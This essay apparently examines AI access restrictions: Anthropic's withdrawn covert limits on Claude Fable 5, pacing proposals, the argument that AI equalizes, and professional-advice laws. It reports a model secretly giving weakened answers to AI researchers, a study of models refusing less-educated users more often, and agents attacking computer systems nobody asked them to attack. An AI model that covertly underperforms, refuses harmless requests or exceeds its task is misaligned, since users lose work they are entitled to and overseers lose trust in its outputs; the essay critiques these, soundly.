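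Researchers objected within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. On 10 June Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible.

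Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised 11 June) describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback model. The restriction on frontier development stayed in place.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so a company has to make it robust, which takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden safeguard can also target requests more narrowly, with few false alarms. This is a reasonable technical argument for secrecy, but the secrecy harmed users, who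 could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

### The tests applied to Fable 5

Anthropic gave two security reasons for the limit. In the system card, it said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit also protected the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Anthropic also gave the commercial reason that its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. In one heading of the revised card, the company calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

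The evidence for this limit was thin compared with the evidence for the biology filter. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had specialists probe the model and ran trials with scientists, including one that compared seven chemists using the model with three who had only the internet. For AI development, it cited a risk report from February and said it was still unsure how severe the danger was. In the same card, Anthropic concludes that the model didn't seem close to replacing its own researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A model can speed up research without doing either, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. Still, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about most of the danger.

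Fit is harder to judge. The limit was narrow, affecting 0.03% of traffic, and it covered training systems and chip design, which are plausible places to look for frontier development. But it applied to everyone who made such requests, whatever their nationality or safety record. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, describes it as aimed at Chinese laboratories and reports that the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers. Ready also objected that small firms now train AI models for ordinary products, as Ready did for a travel app, so nobody can say exactly where frontier work begins. Anthropic could have reduced both problems by verifying who was asking, as it does for security researchers.

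Making the restriction visible didn't make it more precise, and may have made it less so. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filters. People who want a restriction to be both visible and precise may have to accept a later release.

The limit did worst on self-restraint. Anthropic's staff used the unrestricted version of the model extensively before its release, including for AI research, and the company announced no matching limit on its staff in June. Its implicit defence is that its own safeguards are better. That may be true, but a company is poorly placed to judge its own case, and here Anthropic also slowed its competitors by deciding in its own favour.

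A restriction is more likely to be about safety if companies that gain nothing from it also adopt it. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that bans on building competing models are standard across the industry, but this is weak evidence because every company with such a ban benefits from it. By contrast, companies that don't sell vaccines or pathogens have also restricted dangerous biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limit, even if some were competitive, and that the serious mistake was to hide it. Other writers who worry about accelerating AI and have no model to sell would instead stop the developer itself from using a new model to build the next one.

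On 9 June, a researcher whose answers Fable had weakened could not tell that this had happened or contest it. Since the revision, the researcher can see each block and go to another provider, but still has no independent body to appeal to. The critics were able to contest the policy as a whole because Anthropic had published it. A company that had kept quiet would probably have escaped the backlash, which unfortunately gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

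This case would have fallen below Besanson's warning level. Under the revised safeguard, τ is the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The gap is 0.14 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test on which the models scored 80.0 and 69.2, and 0.54 on the harder FrontierCode test, on which they scored 29.3 and 13.4. But the limit affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so τ × κ is at most about 0.0005. The formula averages over all customers, but the limit affected those most likely to compete with Anthropic. If κ counted only firms that develop frontier models, it would be close to 1, and the higher gap estimate would put the case far above the warning level.

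### Howard's proposal and the 14-day wait

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else could use it freely. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company would become dangerously powerful. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but argued that a leading laboratory that does should start by restricting its own staff.

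The proposal would not reliably slow AI, because rivals could use the leading model to catch up, and nothing would stop one of them from overtaking the leader. The frontier would then have advanced, and the duty to abstain would pass to the new leader. The old leader could also keep making progress with weaker models. The proposal also doesn't address Anthropic's worry that other developers have worse safeguards. It works better as a test of a company's sincerity, because a company that accepted it would bear the burden of the slowdown it recommends.

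Anthropic took a small step in this direction in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company may lengthen this period and has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

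In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of a 14-day wait. If developers kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland welcomed the trial as practice but wanted a longer wait.

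The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that even if an AI that nobody could stop were six model generations away, six waits would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it might cause a catastrophe should stop, whatever its competitors do.

The wait improves Anthropic's record on self-restraint because it finally applies to the company's own research. It is still a much lighter burden than the one Anthropic placed on outsiders in June, which had no end date. Compliance is hard to verify from outside, but Amodei reports that independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees have begun working with the company, and they could presumably check.

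According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without assurance that competitors will do the same. The safety argument for this position is serious, because if a careful company waits, a careless one may take the lead. But a leading company that only wants to stay ahead could make the same argument, so it can't show whether Anthropic is acting for safety or just protecting its lead.

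## The argument that AI equalizes and so should not be restricted

A company can restrict its model in good faith and still do harm, if the people who lose access needed it most. The equalizer argument holds that this usually happens. In full, it has five premises:

1. AI improves the work of weaker performers most.
2. Wide access to AI therefore narrows inequality.
3. Restrictions fall hardest on people who have no other source of expertise.
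4. Unequal access to strong models concentrates power.
5. The safety that restrictions add is too small to outweigh these losses.

The conclusion is that companies and governments shouldn't restrict access. Few people defend all five premises together. Jeremy Howard makes the claims about power and safety most fully in an essay, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, repeated parts of them in a speech in February 2026. The claims about skill and inequality come mostly from labour economists, and the claim about people who have no other expert to ask comes from opponents of laws against AI advice.

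### Howard's essay and Altman's speech

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, possibly enforced by licences. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. He concluded that a regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have the full model and could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow.

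Howard expected ambitious outsiders to get around the restrictions. Rich firms and governments would train their own models, for about $100 million at 2023 prices, and criminals would steal or extort copies. Law-abiding people without that kind of money would become the "have-nots".

Howard's argument against regulating AI gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, whereas many others depend on the danger being small. He thought licensing would do limited damage if progress stalled, perhaps some regulatory capture, but that if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the resulting imbalance of power could end in violence or subjection. He wanted governments to regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of its development, hold people liable for the harm they do, and secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

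At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Altman called the democratisation of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" and warned that centralising it in one company or country could lead to ruin (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). He argued that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong so that one thing doesn't go "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control. He also claimed that AI was already improving access to good healthcare and education (The Tribune, *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch*, 2026).

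Altman doesn't conclude that access should be unrestricted. In the same speech he warned that open-source biology models could help people create new pathogens. He also asked for regulation "urgently", according to RTHK's *ChatGPT head calls for urgent AI regulation* (2026). By September he was describing a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* adds that Altman backed safety evaluations and independent auditors. His company profits from wide use of AI and runs one of the stricter vetted access programmes, so he has commercial reasons to defend both openness and limits.

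### Who gains most from AI

A randomized trial in Argentina is the most direct test of whether AI narrows gaps between people with different amounts of schooling. Earlier experiments mostly compared workers within one firm or occupation, where employers had already selected people with similar education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 who were not drawn from a single workplace. Of these, 520 had at most a high school diploma or less than half of a further degree, and 654 had more education.

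Every participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to read a short report with a figure and a table, work out what had gone wrong and propose a solution. About half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded.

The researchers measured scores in standard deviations, based on how widely scores varied among the less educated participants without AI. The more educated group led by 0.548 without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. The less educated group improved by 1.242 and the more educated group by 0.834. Less educated participants with the assistant did much better than more educated participants without it.

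These results also permit a rough estimate of what would happen if only one group had the assistant.

| Who has the assistant | Average score, less educated | Average score, more educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Everyone | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Only the more educated | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

If only more educated people had access to AI, the gap would be two and a half times as wide as in a world without AI. The trial didn't test this arrangement, and nobody proposes to reserve AI office assistants for graduates. But this calculation is the strongest numerical support for the equalizer argument, and it shows that a restriction's effect depends on whom it covers. A ban for everyone would restore the old gap, but exempting well-qualified people could make it much larger.

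When all participants then answered questions about the same business problem without the assistant, the less educated group kept only a little of its gain. The more educated led by 0.300 among people who had never had the assistant and by 0.200 among those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI had mostly improved what people could produce with it, so they would lose most of the benefit if a company cut them off. Among those who had relied heavily on the assistant, people who had spent longer than usual on the task did much better in the follow-up than those who had hurried. But people chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not be the cause.

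Several earlier experiments also found that AI helped less skilled workers more. Cruces and colleagues describe one with 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and less skilled agents improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. In another, with 758 management consultants, performance rose by about 43% among those who had started in the bottom half and 17% among those in the top half.

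But the same literature review lists studies in which stronger performers gained more. AI business advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs had no significant effect on average, because those who were already doing well gained and those who were doing badly lost. Among more than 160,000 software developers, experienced ones got nearly all the benefit. This is likely because entrepreneurs and programmers have to judge which of the AI's suggestions to act on, and the weaker ones lack that judgement.

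Anand and Idan (2026) looked for that kind of judgement directly in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to teach themselves how language models work, for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, but students who were good at using AI, meaning they could write precise requests and check the answers, gained significantly more. Beginners benefited most if they had this skill, and much less if they didn't.

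The paper is unclear about how it measured the skill, listing it among the things students rated in a survey but later stating that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. If students rated themselves, confidence may explain part of the result. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 from the other group. Still, the finding fits the Argentine trial, in which more educated participants wrote more detailed instructions and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text unchanged.

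This new divide may be fairly easy to narrow. When Anand and Idan gave beginners a broad outline of topics to study in a suggested order, their average rose from 38% to 45% and their scores varied less, although the evidence for the improvement was weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

In *AI and jobs*, a review written partly by economists at the International Labour Organisation, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) concluded that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that the evidence is mixed on complex tasks and inconclusive on inequality overall. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. So the claim that AI helps weaker performers most is so far well supported only for short tasks with a clear goal. Nearly all these experiments also used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models may require less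 skill from the user, or may make longer projects possible, in which judgement matters more.

### Why equal performance may not mean equal incomes

Even where AI does equalize performance, it doesn't follow that society becomes more equal. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, built a mathematical model of how both could happen at once. A worker's output on a task that AI can help with is

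y = h × φ + α × A

Here h is the worker's skill, φ is how much the task depends on skill, A is how capable the AI is, and α is how useful the AI is for the task. The AI's contribution, α × A, is the same for every worker.

Suppose φ is 1, two workers have skills of 60 and 100, and AI adds 50 to each. Their outputs rise to 110 and 150, and the better worker's lead falls from 67% to 36%. If AI instead multiplied each worker's output by 1.5, they would produce 90 and 150, and the lead would stay at 67%. Chen and Meng expect the additive pattern for tasks such as routine writing, but they expect AI to favour experienced people in work such as medical diagnosis or complex legal strategy.

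Employers pay for skill partly because it is scarce. Suppose one translator earns $60 a day and another earns $100, and AI makes them almost equally productive. Their pay may settle at $70 and $75, because either can do the job. The gap shrinks from $40 to $5, but their employer pays $15 a day less in total and keeps that money unless competition forces it to cut prices. Chen and Meng argue that value moves in this way from skills to things that AI can't supply, such as private data, computing power and an established customer base. Far fewer people own those than have skills, so total inequality can rise.

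In the model, whether inequality rises depends on who controls the AI. When AI is proprietary, the firms with the best systems gain an advantage, and the gap between their wages and wages elsewhere may widen. When AI is a commodity that every firm can get on similar terms, the equalizing effect is more likely to dominate. This part of the model supports the opponents of restriction, because withholding an AI model's weights helps keep it proprietary. But Chen and Meng claim only to have identified a mechanism, and they explain that existing wage data can't settle whether inequality will rise or fall.

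AI may also change who gets hired. Chen and Meng predict, but have not tested, that if every applicant's AI-assisted work looks good, employers won't be able to tell who is able and may fall back on degrees. That would hurt the people AI was supposed to help. Companies may also hire fewer beginners. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior staff by 13%, though the effects in Denmark were negligible. If firms hire fewer novices, fewer novices will have jobs in which AI could help them perform as well as experts.

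Safety rules are also not the only limit on access to AI. *AI Literacy* (2026), a critical study of the concept, points out that the best models cost money, that using them well takes education, and that the leading ones learned mostly from English-language and Western material. These barriers would remain even if a company removed every safety filter. So even if AI makes people's performance more equal, it does not necessarily make society more equal, although free access to a good model can still help one person a great deal.

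### People with no other expert

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has more to lose from a chatbot's refusal than a landlord who can. There is also some direct evidence that models have refused some users more often than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude on factual questions paired with descriptions of different users. On one of its two tests, all three were less accurate when the user was described as having little education. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 1.83% for Llama 3 and 0.03% for GPT-4. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result shows that whether a model refuses a harmless question can depend on who seems to be asking.

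Laws on professional advice are a harder case, because they apply the same rule to everybody for a reason unrelated to weapons. Illinois enacted one of the strictest on 1 August 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*, it bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, treating patients directly, detecting emotions or producing treatment plans that no clinician reviews. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as appointment reminders. According to IDFPR (2025), the state department that enforces the law, legislators passed it unanimously and violators can be fined up to $10,000.

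There is a good case for protecting patients. A licensed therapist has training and answers to a regulator, who can stop a bad one from practising. Patients usually can't judge the quality of therapy, least of all in a crisis, so they can't protect themselves by shopping around. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* gives protecting patients as its purpose and names "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the unqualified providers it guards against. Restrictions can also be defended on grounds of equality, because if chatbots became the normal therapy for poor people while rich people kept their human therapists, a state might find it easier to stop paying for anything better.

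The law also has supporters who stand to gain from it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the law will protect patients while "also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. The social workers' association, whose members compete with the chatbots, called it a win for the public and for "professional integrity". The law exempts peer support and religious counselling, as *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) notes, so an untrained volunteer may listen to a distressed person's troubles. Legislators had decent reasons for these exemptions, which respect people's choices and their communities, but the exemptions also show that legislators would accept some unlicensed help when it came from a person.

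A New York bill, S7263, would reach beyond therapy to professions including law, medicine, nursing, pharmacy and social work. Anyone who runs a chatbot would be liable for damages if it gave a "substantive" answer that only a licensed professional may give, even if the operator had notified users that they were talking to a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill had reached the Senate floor by 4 March 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. A committee of lawyers supported it in the New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), citing chatbots' growing ability to produce the detailed advice that professionals sell.

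The opposing commentary *New York's AI "professional advice" bill* makes the equalizer argument most concretely. It accepts that people should be able to sue over a chatbot that poses as a doctor. But it argues that a patient who waits weeks for an appointment can meanwhile use AI to research symptoms in their own language, and that the bill would discourage companies from offering this. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) similarly calls impersonation a genuine problem but the bill's liability vague and far too broad.

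These disputes often depend on what people compare the chatbot with. Suppose that out of 100 tenants who receive an eviction notice, 90 respond correctly with a lawyer, 70 with a chatbot and 40 with no help. A regulator who compares the chatbot with a lawyer sees 20 tenants harmed by bad advice. But if the tenants can't get a lawyer, banning the chatbot would harm 30. A worse chatbot would reverse the result. If only 30 tenants responded correctly with its help, a ban would protect those who can't get a lawyer. They may also be the least able to notice a mistake, given how readily the less educated participants in Argentina copied what the assistant wrote.

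The claim that restrictions fall hardest on people with no other access to experts is therefore sound for limits on everyday advice, provided that the advice is better than nothing. These people lose the advice itself if substantive answers are banned, but they lose nothing useful from a ban on impersonation. The claim is much weaker for restrictions that AI companies justify by catastrophic risk. A filter on questions about pathogens mainly hinders biologists, who are usually well educated. It treats researchers without a large institution behind them worst, and they have a fair complaint, but it is about how the company vets people.

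### Four meanings of democratising AI

At the Delhi summit, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi also said that "we must democratise AI", and the head of the United Nations said that it must belong to everyone. These statements are easy to agree with because they can mean several things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguished four of these meanings.

| What people share | Example | Effect of an access restriction |
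|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Anyone can get medical information from a chatbot | Reduces it directly |
| Development of AI | More than 1,000 volunteers helped to build the language model BLOOM | Stops outsiders from studying or adapting a model if the company withholds its weights |
| Profits from AI | A company promises to give away part of any enormous profits | Need not change it, since a government can tax a restricted model too |
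| Governance of AI | A citizens' assembly decides how companies may release a model | Depends on who imposed the restriction |

Howard mainly wants AI's use and development to be shared. Altman adds governance, arguing that people need power as well as tools and wealth. Seger and colleagues think governance comes before use, development and profits. If the public decides through a fair process that only certain people should have a dangerous model, restricting it is the democratic choice, as with some medicines. Spreading a technology that the affected people would rather restrict isn't democratic in any sense that makes the word appealing.

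They also show that people can share the benefits of a tool without sharing the tool. An AI system for discovering drugs is directly useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, and others could use it to find new poisons. If a few vetted laboratories run it and everyone can buy the medicines, most people lose nothing by not having it. This works only if the medicines reach people at a price they can afford, so restricting the tool makes access to its products more important.

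A defender of the equalizer argument can answer that the public had little say in the restrictions of 2026. Companies wrote most of them, and at least one government rule used a secret threshold. This is a fair point, but it supports giving the public control over restrictions rather than ending them. A company that publishes dangerous weights also decides for everyone without consulting the public.

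### Does restriction concentrate power?

Howard's claim about power is the most plausible of the five when applied to frontier models. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff and a few partners can use it to build better products and better models. Besanson observes that competition among public models doesn't erode this advantage, because it lasts as long as the company withholds the model. Access to restricted programmes tends to widen over time, and public models catch up, so the advantage from any one model is usually temporary. But a company could hold a series of such advantages, each helping it build the next.

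But restrictions aren't the main reason a few companies lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies the money needed for computing power as the most immediate source of concentration. Companies that can pay for chips, data centres and electricity build better models, which attract customers, and the companies use the revenue to buy more chips. In 2023 Howard hoped that ordinary people might get around this by pooling their computers over the internet to train models, as volunteers had done for scientific projects. Competing with the leading companies that way has since become much harder.

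Releasing the weights would remove only part of the difference. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes how access to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can be unequal in availability, quality and quantity. Suppose a company releases the weights of its best agent. A student and a bank can now use agents of the same quality, but the student can afford to run one copy and the bank 10,000. In work where many copies help, the bank may gain more from the release than the student does. At the summit, the UN secretary-general proposed a $3 billion fund for AI skills and cheaper computing power, which is aimed at this kind of inequality. Neither safety restrictions nor their removal would do much about it.

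Howard's essay also contains a tension. He argued that restrictions would give a few people enormous power, and that they couldn't work because copies of the weights would leak. These claims are compatible only if the leaks reach some people and not others, since nobody would have a special advantage if everybody had a copy. Howard did fear that firms, states and criminals would get the full model and ordinary people wouldn't. But the better companies can guard a model's weights, the more reason there is to worry about the companies' power and the less reason to worry about criminals.

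Restrictions on AI add to the concentration of power, especially when they cover a model's general abilities and last a long time. A filter that only blocks instructions for making pathogens adds very little, unless the company would itself use pathogens to gain power.

### A tool that arms everyone equally

Suppose a government gave each of a city's million residents a device that could poison the city's water supply. No resident would gain an advantage over any other, and the weakest would have the largest proportional increase in power. But almost everyone would be worse off, because their lives would now depend on the restraint of the least scrupulous resident.

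Giving everyone equal power to harm doesn't benefit the people who would be harmed, so the equalizer argument also depends on the claim that wide access makes people safer, or at least not much less safe. Howard made that claim, writing that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use powerful models to create and to protect. His critics needn't deny this, because in the poison device example the good intentions of 999,990 residents don't protect them if the other ten can kill them.

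Real AI models can also help with defence. In a second version of the thought experiment, the device therefore also helps residents detect and block attacks, and ten residents want to attack. Expected harm depends on how many of those ten have the device and how likely each is to succeed.

| Situation | Attackers with the device | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
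| Restricted, with few leaks | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Restricted, with many leaks | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Open, and defence improves a lot | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Open, and defence improves a little | 10 | 40% | 4 |

If the restriction stops eight of the ten attackers, open access is safer only if it cuts each attacker's chance of success from 50% to below 10%. If the restriction stops only one, even a small improvement in defence makes open access safer. Howard and his opponents mostly disagree about how many attackers a restriction keeps out and how much the extra defenders help.

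Restrictions do sometimes fail badly. Seger and colleagues report that in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but a week later they were on the public internet. When Google withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles, one person reproduced it within 11 days. A filter on a closed model is different, because an attacker who gets past it still doesn't have the weights, and the company can repair the filter.

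Defenders gain most when they can find a weakness before attackers do, fix it once and copy the fix to everybody, as they often can in computer security. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can use AI to find a flaw, and the repair then protects the millions of people who install it, though a small clinic without technical staff may take months to do so. There are good reasons to give defenders a head start and everyone else access later. Seger and colleagues make a similar case for staged release, which gives a society time to strengthen its weak points.

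Biology is less favourable to defenders. A new virus can spread before anyone has identified it, developing a vaccine takes months, and immunity can't be downloaded like a software update. Howard suggested securing the equipment instead, such as the benchtop machines that print DNA. He admitted that this would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He may well be right that equipment controls are worth more than controls on models, but equipment controls that are not yet in place are a poor reason to remove the filters.

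Howard also believed there was time to learn, and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Altman told the Delhi audience that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. AI companies have since found in tests dangerous abilities in biology and hacking that no model had in 2023, so the case for waiting for evidence is now weaker.

The harms of misuse are also unequal. Seger and colleagues mention scams that use a cloned voice, which may harm some groups much more than others. A pensioner who gets a call in a grandchild's voice has no security department to check it, as a bank would. In an epidemic, people who can't work from home or pay for good medical care are usually in more danger than those who can. Many victims will never have used the model, so counting only its users leaves out a large part of the inequality. Concern for the disadvantaged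 is therefore a reason to restrict some abilities as well as to share others.

Altman's trade-off has the same gap. Accepting that some things will go wrong in order to avoid one enormous disaster is sensible if the harm each person causes stays small. With fraud or bad legal advice, it generally does. But one person with an engineered pathogen could cause the enormous disaster, and Altman's own warning about biology models suggests he knows this. The claim that restrictions add too little safety is convincing for everyday advice, uncertain for hacking, and unconvincing for pathogens.

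### Which restrictions the argument defeats

The argument against restriction is strongest for refusals that depend on a user's apparent education or nationality. They deny harmless answers to people who often have few alternatives, and they prevent no harm. The argument also holds for broad bans on legal and medical answers, if those answers are generally better than what people would otherwise get. The case is less clear for therapy, because a patient in crisis can be seriously harmed. A state could require chatbots to refer people in danger to a human, or test the products before sale, without banning helpful conversations altogether.

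Orders that cut off whole nationalities are also open to this objection. They take a model away from a student in a country with no frontier AI company, regardless of what the student has done, while a hostile government may be able to steal a copy or build its own. Such an order could be justified if the model's ability were dangerous enough and the exclusion were temporary, but the burden on innocent people is large.

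The argument fails against narrow filters on the most dangerous biology. Few ordinary users lose anything because of these filters, the possible victims include everyone, and people can still receive medicines developed from that biology. Whether the argument works against withholding model weights depends on the model. Withholding a model that is no more dangerous than those already free to download gives up the benefits of openness without making anyone safer. But if a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, its release could not be undone, and the person who most needed protection would have no say in it.

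*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a general rule of this kind, under which access narrows as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. Anyone could use deliberately limited systems, even anonymously. Stronger systems would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, for approved purposes. The proposal rightly warns against using fear of frontier systems to justify restricting harmless ones. But it treats capability itself as a reason to restrict, and a frontier model is also better at explaining a lease or helping someone apply for a job. If only vetted organisations had that help, the result could resemble the worst row of the Argentine calculation, in which only people who already had an advantage got the assistant.

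A company can avoid much of this by restricting particular abilities instead of whole models. Anthropic's arrangement of November 2026 is closer to that, since the public and vetted users have the same underlying model with different safeguards. The tenant and the job applicant keep nearly all of the model's help, and the virologist has to apply for the rest. The equalizer argument then becomes a demand that a careful researcher at a small university, or a volunteer who maintains software that hospitals depend on, be able to qualify without belonging to a large organisation.

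## Who says safety serves the powerful, and what they claim

Critics who call AI safety restrictions gatekeeping often conflate five claims, which accuse different people and call for different remedies. For example, a volunteer who can't get into a vetted access programme and a White House adviser who opposes new AI laws may both complain of gatekeeping but object to different things.

| Claim | Whom it accuses | A remedy that would follow |
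|---|---|---|
| Safety rules protect incumbents' profits | Large AI companies | Exempt small firms from the rules |
| Closed models concentrate power | Owners of the best models | Share models or computing power more widely |
| Safety experts are a new class of censors | Evaluators and company policy staff | Narrow, published limits on what a model may refuse |
| A few executives and officials decide without the public | Company heads and the officials they deal with | Laws that legislators write in public |
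| Rich countries decide for the rest | The United States and its allies | A say for other countries, and a share of the benefits |

The remedies can conflict. An agency that could block models would give public officials more control over executives, but if every developer had to meet its requirements, small firms would struggle most with the cost.

### The dispute over pacing AI

Several of these claims came up in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so safety work can keep up. AI had begun to speed up work on building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take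 over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. He also proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

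On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to put such limits into law and to let the government block a model's training or release. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of his science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

The rivals' agreement is poor evidence for either side. Companies that seldom agree may have united because they see the same danger, or because they would all gain from competing less. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to a worried company that would lose business by slowing down alone, but a cartel gives its members much the same benefit.

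### Safety rules and incumbents' profits

Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires audits and paperwork that cost any developer $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The large company may welcome the law because it hurts smaller competitors more.

In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. He expects the same from a federal approval process based on model size, which Anthropic could get through but start-ups couldn't.

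Legislators can reply by exempting small firms. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The start-up in the example would have to do neither. For a company just over the threshold, $5 million would be 1% of revenue, a real cost but unlikely to drive it out of business. These duties also only require companies to publish and report, whereas the aviation board could refuse a new airline permission to operate. The claim that safety rules keep out start-ups is therefore weak when applied to this law.

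A revenue threshold that satisfies Sacks may reduce safety somewhat, though. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Small developers' models can be dangerous too, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about downloadable models.

Sacks has a better case against a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. The bill contains a $500 million revenue test and a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used to train a model, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Sacks objects that the leading models take roughly 10²⁷ calculations, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

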